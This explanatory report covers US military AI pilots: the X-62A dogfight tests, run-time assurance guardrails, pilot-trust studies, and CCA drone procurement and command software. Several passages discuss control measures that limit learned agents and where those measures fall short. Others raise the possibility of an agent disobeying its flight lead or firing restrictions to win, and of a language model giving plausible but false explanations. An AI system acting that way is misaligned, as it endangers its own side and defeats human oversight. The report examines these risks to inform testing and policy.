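The Washington Times pointed out that neither DARPA nor AFRL said who won, and Kohler's account doesn't give the number of fights. The flights are therefore good evidence that a learned agent can manoeuvre hard near another aircraft without its safety pilot stepping in, but not that it can beat a human pilot in the air. The tests continued in 2024, and in May Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the jet while an agent chased a crewed aircraft at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

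### Run-time assurance

Engineers can't yet prove how a large neural network will behave in every situation, but they can put a simpler program between the network and the controls to change any command that would take the aircraft past a limit. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this method, known as run-time assurance, the most likely near-term way to certify advanced control systems. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system works on the same principle, with a human pilot in place of the network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs and Mote, 2021) describes how the system saved a student who did not respond to an instructor's repeated radio calls, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

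That system takes over completely for a few seconds. A gentler kind, called Guardrails, flew on the X-62A in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, explain that it constantly predicts what would happen if the jet began a level 180-degree turn at that moment. From the prediction it takes the smallest margin, *h*, by which the jet would stay inside its limits. It then mixes two commands:

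command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × turn command, where λ = e^(−β*h*)

The constant β sets how early the mixing starts. When the margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot's command goes through almost unchanged. When the margin reaches zero, λ is 1 and only the turn command goes through.

In one test, the jet began just below 21,000 feet, with a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling. As the margin shrank, λ rose. Halfway through that rise, at λ = 0.5, a pilot asking for 3g when the turn command was 1g would have got 2g. The jet stayed below the ceiling, and the pilot regained full control by steering away from it. The pilot then tried the same thing at the floor, and the jet stayed above it.

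Guardrails passed all 14 tests, although in a test with a 4g limit, the measured load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft takes a moment to respond. The mathematical guarantee assumes a simplified aircraft and no wind. Engineers would therefore have to leave a margin when setting the limits.

A human pilot flew all of these tests and deliberately tried to break the limits. That made the tests demanding, but a learned agent might react differently. It trained in a simulator where the aircraft did what it commanded, and it could behave oddly when another program alters those commands. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School installed an outside company's agent on the X-62A and tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The Air Force did not say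 how often the rules intervened.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* describes another of the X-62A's protections, safety trips that switch off the experimental software and return the jet to normal F-16 handling. A drone would then need a second program to take over and fly it home.

Run-time assurance works for limits that engineers can express as numbers, such as height, g or distance from a boundary, but it can't check whether the agent is chasing the right aircraft.

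### Measuring whether pilots trust it

DARPA said it created ACE to increase trust in combat autonomy, and it used dogfighting as the test problem. The researchers wanted to know whether pilots would let an agent fly the dogfight while they did other work. A pilot who trusts the agent too little keeps watching it and neglects that work, but relying on it too much can cause the pilot to miss its mistakes.

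The University of Iowa ran the flight experiments in two-seat L-29 jet trainers with sensors that recorded pilots' physical responses. Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, had nine pilots do a mission management task in flight while monitoring an agent that controlled their own aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded how often pilots disengaged the agent, how much they looked across to check on it, and their mental workload. Questionnaire-style measures supported these as possible indicators of trust. But a commander would need to know whether a given pilot's trust was too high, too low or about right, and the team could not yet tell.

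In a later experiment, Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, found that a system for guiding how pilots divided their attention raised trust and performance on the other tasks, and lowered mental workload. The agents in this study only appeared to be flying the aircraft. More trust is an improvement only if the agent is trustworthy.

Slides published by NDIA, a defence industry association, describe the difficulty of designing displays that show a pilot how far to trust an agent. The agent's chance of winning was hard to estimate, and the estimate was useful only if it was reliable. The agent also reassessed the fight several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display to a speed people could follow.

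In these experiments, the pilots sat in the aircraft that the agent was flying, or seemed to be flying. They could feel a bad manoeuvre as it began and take the controls. A pilot leading a drone from another aircraft can do neither, so the results may not carry over well to teaming.

### What a dogfight leaves out

Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that seeing ACE as a dogfighting project "misses the point". He saw the dogfight as a hard problem on which to learn how to flight-test such software, with lessons that apply to any task. This is a fair claim about testing but less convincing about the agents' own skills, because a dogfight between two aircraft requires only one of the five decisions, the flight path.

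The AlphaDogfight simulator gave the agents their opponent's position, so they had no sensors to point. They had no target to choose because the only other aircraft was always the enemy. The simulator also counted damage automatically whenever the opponent was in the cone, so the agents had no trigger and never had to make a firing decision or wait for permission.

The agents also took no orders from a lead. A wingman may have to abandon a fight it is winning because its lead needs it elsewhere, but Lockheed's agent received no reward for obeying instructions. Engineers could add such a reward, but they would then have to test whether the agent still obeyed when disobeying would win the fight.

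*Automating Flight Control* describes a later, simulated round of ACE that involved teamwork, with two friendly F-16s fighting one enemy. Javorsek explained in the paper that this setup let testers assess how agents handled firing restrictions meant to protect their own side. A drone that flies well but ignores such restrictions would be more dangerous to its lead than a clumsy one.

A flight lead gains a drone that manoeuvres without help, but this is useful only if the drone also keeps to its task.

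### Real sensors and standard F-16s

The X-62A's early agents faced very little uncertainty. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a test pilot's paper, noted that the aircraft did not use real sensors or face uncooperative opponents. The Air Force partly addressed this in April 2026, when an agent on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of a T-38 trainer over eight flights (Ryan, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, 2026). An intercept is easier than a dogfight because the agent has to reach a good position but does not have to outfight an opponent. Still, the flights showed that an agent can work from data from a sensor on its own aircraft.

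The software had also flown too little. Javorsek complained in 2022 that developers of self-driving cars had thousands of vehicles and hundreds of millions of miles, while air combat software had one aircraft and very few hours. He wanted to convert full squadrons, but the Air Force and DARPA have so far converted a handful of F-16s under VENOM, the Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model.

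*DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the first VENOM F-16 flew about two years after the modifications began. DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July that an agent had controlled one in flight at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A test pilot took off, flipped a switch to hand control to the agent, and later took control back to land. The conversion kit automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the F-16's core software, so the agent must use the same equipment as a human pilot.

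James Valpiani, the former Test Pilot School commandant who was then running the work at DARPA, told Aerospace America that all earlier research by DARPA and the Air Force had substituted some kind of simulation for a pilot's real experience. The X-62A's infrared intercepts three months earlier are at least a partial exception. His claim about the range of equipment is better supported, since a VENOM agent must also handle the F-16's communications and realistic models of its weapons.

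### Combat beyond visual range

The VENOM jets are now used in a DARPA programme called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), on which the agency has spent more than $132 million. The programme is meant to take agents from dogfights to combat beyond visual range, in which pilots who can't see each other fight with radar and missiles. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes this as the main form of air combat today. A dogfight is largely a problem of geometry, while at long range much depends on deciding when to switch on the radar and when to fire, possibly with incomplete or false information.

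DARPA's *AIR* lists working sensors, larger fights, changing conditions and deceptive opponents as things earlier research had avoided. The agents will start with basic dogfighting and move on to one-against-one fights at increasing distances. In the two-against-two fights that follow, an agent has to keep clear of its wingman, divide up targets and follow training rules. The last stage is four against four, which Valpiani said takes a new human pilot perhaps one to two years to master. At that stage, DARPA could begin to fill the gaps in teamwork and target choice that the dogfights left.

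In late 2026 most of that work was still ahead. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights flown by machine-learned pilots as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step. In Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*, Patrick Highland, who led the 2022 trust study and took over AIR from Valpiani, described a planned move from single aircraft to several.

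DARPA plans to test the agents on an uncrewed aircraft and then pass them to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. The Air Force ordered that programme's first drones into production a month before DARPA announced the VENOM flight, so agents from AIR would probably reach those drones as a later upgrade.

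## Collaborative Combat Aircraft from plan to production, 2022 to 2026

The Air Force's budget request for the 2025 fiscal year included $8.9 billion over five years for drone wingmen called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). According to *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, a 2024 paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute, the programme would spend more in its first two years than Skyborg, ACE and four other forerunners had spent in total over ten years. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two types of CCA into production, less than ten months after the first of them flew.

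### Too few fighters

Gen. Mark Kelly, then head of Air Combat Command, said in September 2021 that the Air Force's fighter fleet "will not succeed" in plausible wars with China over Taiwan. CSIS supported this with figures from the Mitchell Institute, an air power research group. By 2022 the Air Force's fleet was less than half its 1990 size, and roughly 80 percent of its fighters had outlasted their planned service lives.

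Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said the United States could "never afford" enough crewed aircraft to keep a numerical edge over China, Air & Space Forces Magazine (2024) reported. The price of each new generation of fighters has risen more than tenfold every 20 years on average, and Kendall expected the next one to cost "multiple hundreds of millions" of dollars per aircraft. The Air Force also could not quickly replace heavy losses, because an F-35 arrives two to three years after the service orders and pays for it, and the factories can build only about 150 a year.

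A drone needs no ejection seat, cockpit displays or life support, which should make it cheaper to build. It may also be cheaper to operate. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) reports officials' view that crews could train with the drones virtually. The drones would then fly less and need less maintenance.

Kendall described CCAs as remotely controlled versions of the sensor pods, jamming pods and weapons that fighters carry under their wings. A pilot with two drones would have more missiles and sensors, and could send the drones closer to the enemy than the fighter itself.

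### Where the figure of 1,000 came from

In March 2023 Kendall told Air Force planners to assume a fleet of 1,000 CCAs. TWZ's *200 NGAD Fighters, 1,000 Advanced Drones In USAF’s Future Plans* (2023) gives the sum behind it. Kendall assumed two drones for each of 200 future crewed fighters, from a project called Next-Generation Air Dominance (NGAD), and two for each of 300 F-35s:

(2 × 200) + (2 × 300) = 1,000

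The planners needed a number to work out bases, training ranges and maintenance. Kendall said it was not a purchasing target and called it "somewhat arbitrary". He also did not know what the final ratio of drones to fighters would be, according to Rosenberg in *Aiming high*. In April 2024 Kendall told Congress that the Air Force might eventually buy between 1,000 and 2,000 drones. That September he told reporters that the service was considering operations with more drones than it had previously disclosed (Rosenberg 2024, *AFA 2024*).

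*Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* (Seck, 2026) still gave the 1,000 figure as the long-term aim. The pairings behind that figure have changed more. The Air Force told Congress that the first crewed partner would be the F-22, which Kendall had not included in his calculation. It was still considering its other fighters as partners, according to Everstine in *USAF*.

The expected price rose early. The research programme that preceded Skyborg had aimed for a drone costing $3 million, and Skyborg's price range reached $20 million. Kendall estimated that a CCA would cost $25 million to $30 million. At that price, 1,000 drones would cost $25 billion to $30 billion instead of $3 billion. The House of Representatives tried to write the $3 million target into its 2024 defence bill, but Kendall strongly opposed the target.

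CSIS thought the higher price might be reasonable for a drone with good sensors and weapons. It was still well below the $80 million to $110 million that the Pentagon had recently paid for each F-35. But Kendall wanted at least two drones per fighter, which could add $50 million to $60 million to the cost of each fighter they accompanied.

### Two different drones

Five companies held early CCA contracts. On 24 April 2024 the Air Force chose two of them to build and fly test aircraft: General Atomics, which makes the Gray Eagle, and Anduril, a newer company backed by venture capital. Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman could keep working at their own expense and bid again for production.

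General Atomics based its drone on the experimental XQ-67A, which prioritised endurance over speed and manoeuvrability. In 2023, Anduril bought the company that had designed its drone, the Fury. Anduril developed the Fury as a high-performance aircraft for several kinds of mission. The General Atomics prototype, the YFQ-42A, first flew on 27 August 2025. Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October, using the company's own flight software.

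The "Y" marks a prototype, so the production aircraft are the FQ-42A and FQ-44A. In September 2026 the Air Force named them Vengeance and Fury (Stassis, *Vengeance and Fury*, 2026). General Atomics had earlier called its drone Dark Merlin.

| | FQ-42A Vengeance | FQ-44A Fury |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | General Atomics | Anduril |
| Design emphasis | Endurance, in the aircraft it is based on | High performance |
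| AIM-120 air-to-air missile | Launched from an internal bay | Carried externally in tests |
| Range | No separate figure with the June 2026 orders | Combat radius "significantly exceeds" that of current crewed fighters, according to Anduril |
| Sensors | No details with the June 2026 orders | No details with the June 2026 orders |
| Price | Secret; under about $30 million | Secret; under about $30 million |

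Where a drone carries its missiles affects how close to the enemy its lead can send it. A missile under the wing adds drag and reflects radar, while an internal bay hides the missile but limits its size and how many the drone can carry. Singsit (2026), in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, reports a test in which General Atomics' drone launched an AIM-120 from its bay.

The missing sensor details make it hard to judge what either drone adds to a team. A drone with its own radar or infrared sensor could search ahead while the fighter keeps its radar off, but one that only carries missiles would need something else to find the targets. The Air Force expects to refit both types with different equipment for different missions, so what a drone adds may vary from one aircraft to the next.

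### The crash and the April exercise

In April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff from a company-owned airport in California. General Atomics blamed the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, an error that can make it move the controls too far or not far enough. Engineers corrected the software, and YFQ-42A flights resumed in May. The pause lasted roughly six weeks according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, or about a month according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones*.

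The error was in flight autonomy, the basic kind of software that Skyborg had tested, not in the choice of tactics or targets. This software has to handle more variation on a CCA, because weight and balance change with each combination of fuel, missiles and equipment. A crewed aircraft can have the same kind of fault, but its pilot might feel and correct it.

Earlier that month the Air Force had finished an exercise with CCAs at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron based at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, ran it to learn how airmen would use the drones. According to Shephard Media's *Industry makes strides on CCA programme* (2026), the unit flew several sorties to test and refine procedures for operating and supplying a CCA where an enemy might attack. Air Combat Command (2026) called the exercise critical to the programme.

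The exercise concentrated on launching drones and keeping them supplied, so it is better evidence of where they could be based than of how well a pilot could lead them. The unit was trying out field procedures unusually early, while the manufacturers and a separate team at Edwards were still testing the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* presents this overlap as a way to get the drones into service faster. The Senate Armed Services Committee was less sure and asked for a report on whether the unit duplicated other testing.

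### The June 2026 orders

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril. It had reopened the competition to all five original companies and then chosen the same two. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who ran the Air Force's fighter programmes, said that the crash had not affected the decision.

The contracts cover the first three batches, or lots, and should give the Air Force at least 150 drones by the end of the decade. Helfrich promised the companies an equal opportunity to win orders but would not say how the Air Force would divide the lots between them. The split depends partly on how quickly each company can deliver. The Air Force did not disclose the value of either contract, and it keeps the price of each drone secret.

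The Air Force asked Congress for $996.5 million to start buying CCAs in fiscal year 2027. At $30 million each, that would buy about 33 drones, though some of the money would probably go to spare parts and ground equipment. It also requested $1.431 billion for further development, up from $891 million the year before, according to Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031* (2026).

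Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Orders Both General Atomics' FQ-42 And Anduril's FQ-44 Into Production*, argued that buying two designs reduces risk. The April crash illustrates why, since a fault that grounds one type would leave the other flying unless both used the faulty part or software. Two types also give commanders a choice between endurance and performance, but they require a second set of spare parts, and mechanics must learn to maintain both.

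### Software sold separately

The Air Force is buying mission autonomy, the software that carries out a pilot's tasks, separately from the aircraft. Six companies may compete to supply it: Anduril, Collins Aerospace, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Shield AI. In June the Air Force gave Anduril, Collins and Shield AI six-month contracts to bring their software as close as possible to the standard for first operational use. The competition then runs as follows:

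1. After six months, around mid-December 2026, the Air Force assesses the three companies' software and keeps one or two of them.
2. Those companies get another six months to reach the required standard.
3. By summer 2027 the Air Force picks a primary supplier for the first CCAs.
4. About three years into the arrangement, it plans a large fly-off between the six companies' software, and may then change supplier.

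The Air Force can also buy licences from any of the six at any time during the six-year contracts. It will pay the full fee only if the software meets its users' needs.

CSIS set out the case for this approach. If one company supplies both the aircraft and the software, the Air Force may have to accept a weak version of one to get a good version of the other. Buying them separately also lets software companies compete without building a jet. Shield AI, for instance, put its software on another company's target drone in 180 days. The government-owned interface standard lets engineers change mission software without recertifying the flight controls, which was also an aim of Skyborg.

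CSIS also acknowledged the reasonable case for designing hardware and software together, as Apple and the Chinese drone maker DJI do successfully. During Skyborg, the Mitchell Institute's Caitlin Lee had raised a related problem, that developers must keep adapting artificial intelligence to each aircraft. The CCA competition should test this better than Skyborg did, because the primary supplier's software will have to work on two quite different drones and handle combat tasks as well as navigation.

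In early testing, Collins software flew on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI software on the YFQ-44A. Anduril's software has since flown on a CCA too. In November 2026, Shield AI's program flew CCAs in formation for the first time and carried out beyond-visual-range air combat tactics, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026).

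Anduril is the only company with both aircraft and software contracts. If it wins the software competition, General Atomics' drone will run software from its rival for aircraft orders. This is possible because the government controls the interfaces, but the Air Force will have to make sure that Anduril puts as much effort into its competitor's aircraft as into its own.

### From 150 drones to 500

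The first Fury from Anduril's new Ohio factory left the production line in July 2026, and General Atomics had begun making the FQ-42A by then (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*). In September the Air Force received an FQ-42 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada (Singsit, 2026, *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances*).

That month Air Force Secretary Troy Meink also raised the target to at least 500 CCAs in service by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). If the Air Force has only the promised minimum of 150 at the end of 2030, it will need another 350 in two years, or 175 a year. That is more than the number of F-35s the factories could deliver each year when CSIS was writing.

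Industry may be able to manage it. Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* (2026) mentions a new CCA production line that could build 150 aircraft a year. In October General Atomics brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help it build more (Trevithick 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up*). Actual output could be lower, because Congress has to fund the orders each year and engine and electronics suppliers have to keep up.

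The Air Force has been slower to decide what to buy next. It first wanted Increment 2, the second batch of designs, to be stealthier and more advanced. War games then suggested that large numbers of simpler drones would be more useful in the Pacific. Tirpak (2025) reported in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Missions Come into Focus* that Meink was leaning towards a cheaper, less sophisticated drone.

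In late 2025 the Air Force gave preliminary contracts for Increment 2 to nine companies, which it did not name. Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A has an official CCA designation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’* reported that in March 2026 Gen. Dale White, who had helped run Skyborg and now oversaw CCA, asked whether the service might do better to build more of the first two types. Meink's September target points toward that option, though the Air Force had not published firm requirements for Increment 2 when it placed the June orders.

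### Can the price stay low?

CSIS worried that the Air Force would gradually turn a cheap drone into an expensive one. Uncrewed aircraft can still be expensive. The Global Hawk, a spy drone, can cost $130 million or more because of its elaborate sensors and small production run. Gen. David Allvin, then the Air Force's top officer, shared this concern and warned against adding requirements "like Christmas tree ornaments".

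CSIS also thought the Air Force was looking for savings in the wrong place. Most of the discussion concerned drones with lower performance and shorter lives, but more efficient manufacturing might save as much. CSIS cited SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which a government cost model predicted would cost almost $4 billion to develop under normal management. SpaceX spent about $400 million developing both it and an earlier rocket. Similar savings may not be possible for military aircraft, but the example shows that a new company can spend far less than an official estimate.

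Helfrich said in June 2026 that both drones met or beat the goal of one-third of an F-35's price. White had said in March that the programme set a cost limit early and had stayed "well within" it. Outsiders cannot check either statement while the price is secret. It is also unclear whether the figure of about $30 million includes a licence for the separately bought software.

White added that the Air Force was finding more uses for the drones, including some "in lieu of a manned platform", and that this changed how it thought about cost. This is sensible, because a drone that can do a fighter's job is worth more than one that carries two spare missiles. But the same reasoning can make a cheap aircraft expensive, because each improvement is justified by comparison with something that costs more.

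Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against government waste, raised the concern in *Trouble on the Horizon* (2024) that the Air Force and Navy would pay twice for similar CCA equipment. The Air Force's shared software standard partly addresses this, because other services and aircraft can use it. The services could still buy separate engines or sensors.

### Range and bases

The first CCAs may not fly much farther than the fighters they accompany. Thomas Lawhead, then a senior Air Force planner, said their range would be about the same as current fighters', "potentially a little bit longer", according to Aviation Week's *USAF Considering Aerial Refueling Early CCAs*. Anduril makes a stronger claim about the Fury's range, but neither Lawhead nor the company gave a figure.

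Fighters can extend their range by refuelling in flight, but a drone that cannot do so would have to turn back sooner or take off closer to the fighting. Lawhead expected later CCAs to refuel in the air and left open whether the first ones could. Range also limits which crewed aircraft the drones can support. Kendall said in 2023 that a drone able to keep up with the long-range B-21 bomber did not look cost-effective, though CCAs based farther forward might still work with the bomber.

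The Air Force wants to spread its aircraft across many small bases so that Chinese missiles cannot destroy them all at once. Helfrich said CCAs would not have to use the same airfields as crewed fighters, and Anduril says the Fury can use short runways. In August 2026 the Air Force took five companies' portable ground control systems to Ohio to test them in conditions like those at a temporary base, according to Air Force Materiel Command (2026). The April exercise at Edwards had already tested some of the supply procedures.

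These tests cover how to run a few drones from a simple base. The Congressional Research Service raised the harder question of how the Air Force would store and transport hundreds of them. The Air Force chose Beale Air Force Base in California, across the Pacific from Taiwan, as the preferred home for a drone unit ready to deploy quickly. Anduril says the Fury can fly itself anywhere in the world in stages. Its fuel, missiles and ground crews would still have to travel separately, and each small base would need its own supplies.

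### Building while still testing

Concurrency means producing an aircraft before testing is complete. It saves time, but if tests reveal a fault, the manufacturer has to repair the aircraft it already built. GAO objected to the practice on the F-35. Michael Sullivan, a GAO director, told a House subcommittee that similar plans had caused delays and cost overruns elsewhere because the designs were not mature enough (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Raising a Concurrency Concern*).

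The Air Force accepts this risk openly. The slides in its *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* state that "Schedule is sacred – Concurrency is expected". They also endorse risk-tolerant flight testing, and their list of the programme's lessons includes exercises that continued despite the crash. When the service ordered production, the choice of primary software was still a year away. The test aircraft had carried inert missiles, but the live-fire test did not take place until July.

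GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered a fast-track purchasing route between 2018 and 2025 had started with immature technology. GAO did not assess CCA separately, so this shows a common weakness in fast-track programmes but does not establish that CCA shares it.

The Air Force responds that both drones met its requirements and were ready for full production. Helfrich said the production aircraft were fundamentally the same as the prototypes, and Anduril had already used its production tools and methods to build some of them. Concurrency may also be less risky when so much depends on software. Engineers fixed the autopilot error behind the April crash within weeks and could install the correction on any number of finished drones. A weak wing or an undersized weapons bay would be much harder to fix once the Air Force had 150 aircraft.

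The Air Force had a reason to move quickly. According to intelligence reports cited by CSIS, China's leader had told its armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. On the Air Force's current schedule, most of the first 150 CCAs will arrive after that date. More testing before production would have delayed them further.

### Addition or replacement

Kendall promised in 2023 that CCAs would complement crewed fighters and that they "will not impact the planned crewed fighter inventory". The Air Force repeated this in a 2025 report to Congress, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, described CCAs as enhancing crewed aircraft rather than replacing them.

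Later statements have been less clear about whether CCAs will replace crewed fighters. White spoke in March 2026 about how much the drones could do in place of a crewed aircraft. In September Meink said the 500 CCAs would perform "many of the same missions that we do with manned fighters today". Neither announced a cut in fighters, and CCAs can do part of a fighter's job without replacing it. A pair carrying missiles for an F-22, for example, still depends on the pilot who leads them.

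Budget pressure could still lead the Air Force to buy drones in place of crewed fighters rather than in addition to them. The service justified the drones by arguing that it could not afford enough crewed fighters, and drones and fighters now compete for the same budget. If it buys fewer fighters to pay for drones, it will also have fewer pilots in the air to lead them. The ratio would then rise above Kendall's two drones per fighter, and each pilot would have to direct more drones or leave more decisions to software.

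## How a pilot's order reaches the drone and what the software decides

When a fighter pilot orders a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) to patrol an area, the order goes through a tablet, a computer in the fighter, a radio link and two layers of software on the drone. The pilot chooses the task and the area, and the software works out how to fly the patrol. An F-22 pilot first directed a CCA in flight in early October 2026. Before that, fighter pilots had practised with a surrogate aircraft, while people on the ground gave the CCAs their orders.

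### One order, stage by stage

Suppose an F-22 pilot wants a drone to patrol 60 km ahead and watch for enemy aircraft. The pilot enters the order on the pilot vehicle interface, the display for giving a drone its tasks. A February 2026 test over California used Bashi, an interface made by the software company Autonodyne, with an MQ-20 Avenger, a large jet drone that had also flown Skyborg's software. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026) lists four kinds of order: carry out tactical manoeuvres, adjust waypoints, fly a combat air patrol, and engage an airborne threat. On a combat air patrol, an aircraft circles in a set area, ready to intercept anything hostile.

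The pilot has to pick at least the drone, the task and the area. A mistake here is hard to catch later, because every step after it can work correctly and still send the drone to the wrong place.

Executives at companies developing these interfaces have doubts about tablets. Michael Atwood, who runs advanced programmes at General Atomics, tried one in a jet and found it "really hard to fly the airplane" while also thinking about a drone, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. John Clark, then head of Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, thought a touchscreen might be the fastest way to begin experimenting but not the final answer. The Air Force is still starting with tablets, and its 2026 budget request included kits of tablets and cables that would let F-22s control CCAs, TWZ reported.

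The order next reaches a computer module in the F-22 called the Government Reference Architecture Compute Environment (GRACE). *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (Cenciotti, 2026) describes GRACE as a way to install "non-traditional F-22 software" and give the jet more processing power and new pilot interfaces. The module passes the order from the tablet to the radio and makes no tactical choices. The main risk is that the drone rejects the message or misreads part of it because its software doesn't match the fighter's.

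For a test in October 2025, engineers fitted one L3Harris radio in the F-22 and another in the MQ-20 drone. Both were software-defined radios, which can switch to a different type of signal with new code instead of new hardware. An enemy can jam the signal, and the fighter's own body can block it during a turn. Transmitting can also reveal a stealth fighter's position. A single order to patrol needs much less radio traffic than steering the drone turn by turn, which is one reason to leave the details to software.

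On the drone, mission autonomy software turns an order such as "patrol here" into a plan by choosing the shape of the circuit, the speed, the turning points and where to point the sensors. General Atomics' version draws on a library of "skills", one of which the company demonstrated on an MQ-20 on 24 February 2026. According to the company's *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Autonomy at USAF Exercise Using IR Sensing* (2026), the drone tracked airborne targets with an infrared sensor and estimated their distance without using radar. An infrared sensor measures a target's direction but not its range, so software typically estimates the range from how the direction changes as the drone moves.

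This ability would suit a patrol because the drone could search without revealing itself. But the software could misjudge the range and treat an aircraft outside the patrol area as if it were inside. General Atomics gave no figures for the accuracy of the range estimates.

Bad decisions by mission autonomy may be harder to notice than a broken link, because the drone keeps flying smoothly. Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, said people had to be able to "intuitively assess the inputs and the outputs". Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the Experimental Operations Unit, wants pilots to ask a large language model after each flight why the drone acted as it did. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* reported that this tool was still in development. It could help a pilot prepare for the next flight, but someone would have to check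 its answers against the drone's recorded data, because a language model can give a plausible but wrong reason.

Flight autonomy then moves the control surfaces and the throttle. Jason Levin, Anduril's head of engineering, wrote that the YFQ-44A does this "independent of human command" (Ryan, *Anduril's YFQ-44A Takes First Flight*). The F-22 pilot therefore cannot take over by hand if this layer fails. An autopilot error in this layer caused the April 2026 YFQ-42A crash.

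Finally, the drone reports back to the pilot. In a 2026 test with an F-35, it sent its location, altitude and velocity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*. The pilot can then leave the patrol as it is, move it or cancel it. Late reports are a problem at jet speeds because if the data are ten seconds old, a drone flying at 250 metres per second is 2.5 km from where the display shows it.

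Of the five decisions, an order to patrol therefore leaves the detailed flight path and most of where the sensors point to software, within the pilot's chosen area. The order does not determine who picks a target or releases a weapon.

### The standard between the two layers

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) sets out how mission autonomy software and flight autonomy software connect. Every drone that follows the standard must have its own flight software, and all mission software must be able to connect to it. When a person orders a take-off, for example, the mission software passes the instruction to the flight software, which gets the aircraft into the air.

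A standard connection saves more work as the number of products grows. Without one, engineers would have to connect each mission program to each type of drone separately, so six programs and two types of drone would need 6 × 2 = 12 connections. With a standard, engineers adapt each product once, which makes 6 + 2 = 8 adaptations. With five types of drone, the totals would be 30 connections without the standard and 11 adaptations with it.

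Ben Bradley of Shield AI said the company needs only weeks to put Hivemind, its mission autonomy software, on a new aircraft. Hivemind had already flown the MQ-20, several Kratos drones and a version of the Lakota helicopter. These aircraft vary more than those that flew Skyborg's software, so they are better evidence that the same program can move between aircraft. But a few weeks may not be enough for the continued adaptation to each aircraft that Caitlin Lee thought necessary during Skyborg.

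The standard also does not make different programs behave alike. Jensen noted that the programs were neither the same nor fully equal. Two drones with different software could therefore carry out the same patrol order differently, and an update could change how a familiar drone behaves. Brig. Gen. David Epperson, who commanded the Air Force Warfare Center, expected the Experimental Operations Unit's flights to show how crews should train for such changes and how the changes affect the "quarterback", the Air Force's nickname for the pilot directing the drones.

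### The February 2026 flights

In early February 2026, Collins Aerospace's mission autonomy software, Sidekick, flew General Atomics' YFQ-42A. A person on the ground managed the software, and Military Times (2026) reported that the drone carried out commands for more than four hours. Hivemind first flew on Anduril's YFQ-44A later that month. Helfrich revealed the flight on 25 February and said both programs had "performed as expected".

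During the YFQ-44A flight, the drone switched from Hivemind to Anduril's own program, Lattice. Anduril reported that Lattice then completed the same test points as Hivemind.

The switch is good evidence that the standard works, because two companies' programs controlled one drone through the same connection. It also suggests that flight autonomy can keep a drone safe while its mission software changes. But the company that makes Lattice also built the YFQ-44A, so its engineers knew the aircraft far better than an outside supplier's would.

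The tests were also basic. Jensen compared the software to a student pilot, who first has to show that they can fly, stay in their assigned airspace and avoid other aircraft. Switching programs in the middle of a fight would be much harder, because the second program would need data on what the first had been doing, including the targets it was tracking and the orders still in force.

Each program flew only one of the two CCA types in these tests. Bradley said Shield AI also had to fly General Atomics' drone in simulation, but the Air Force did not have time to try every pairing in the air.

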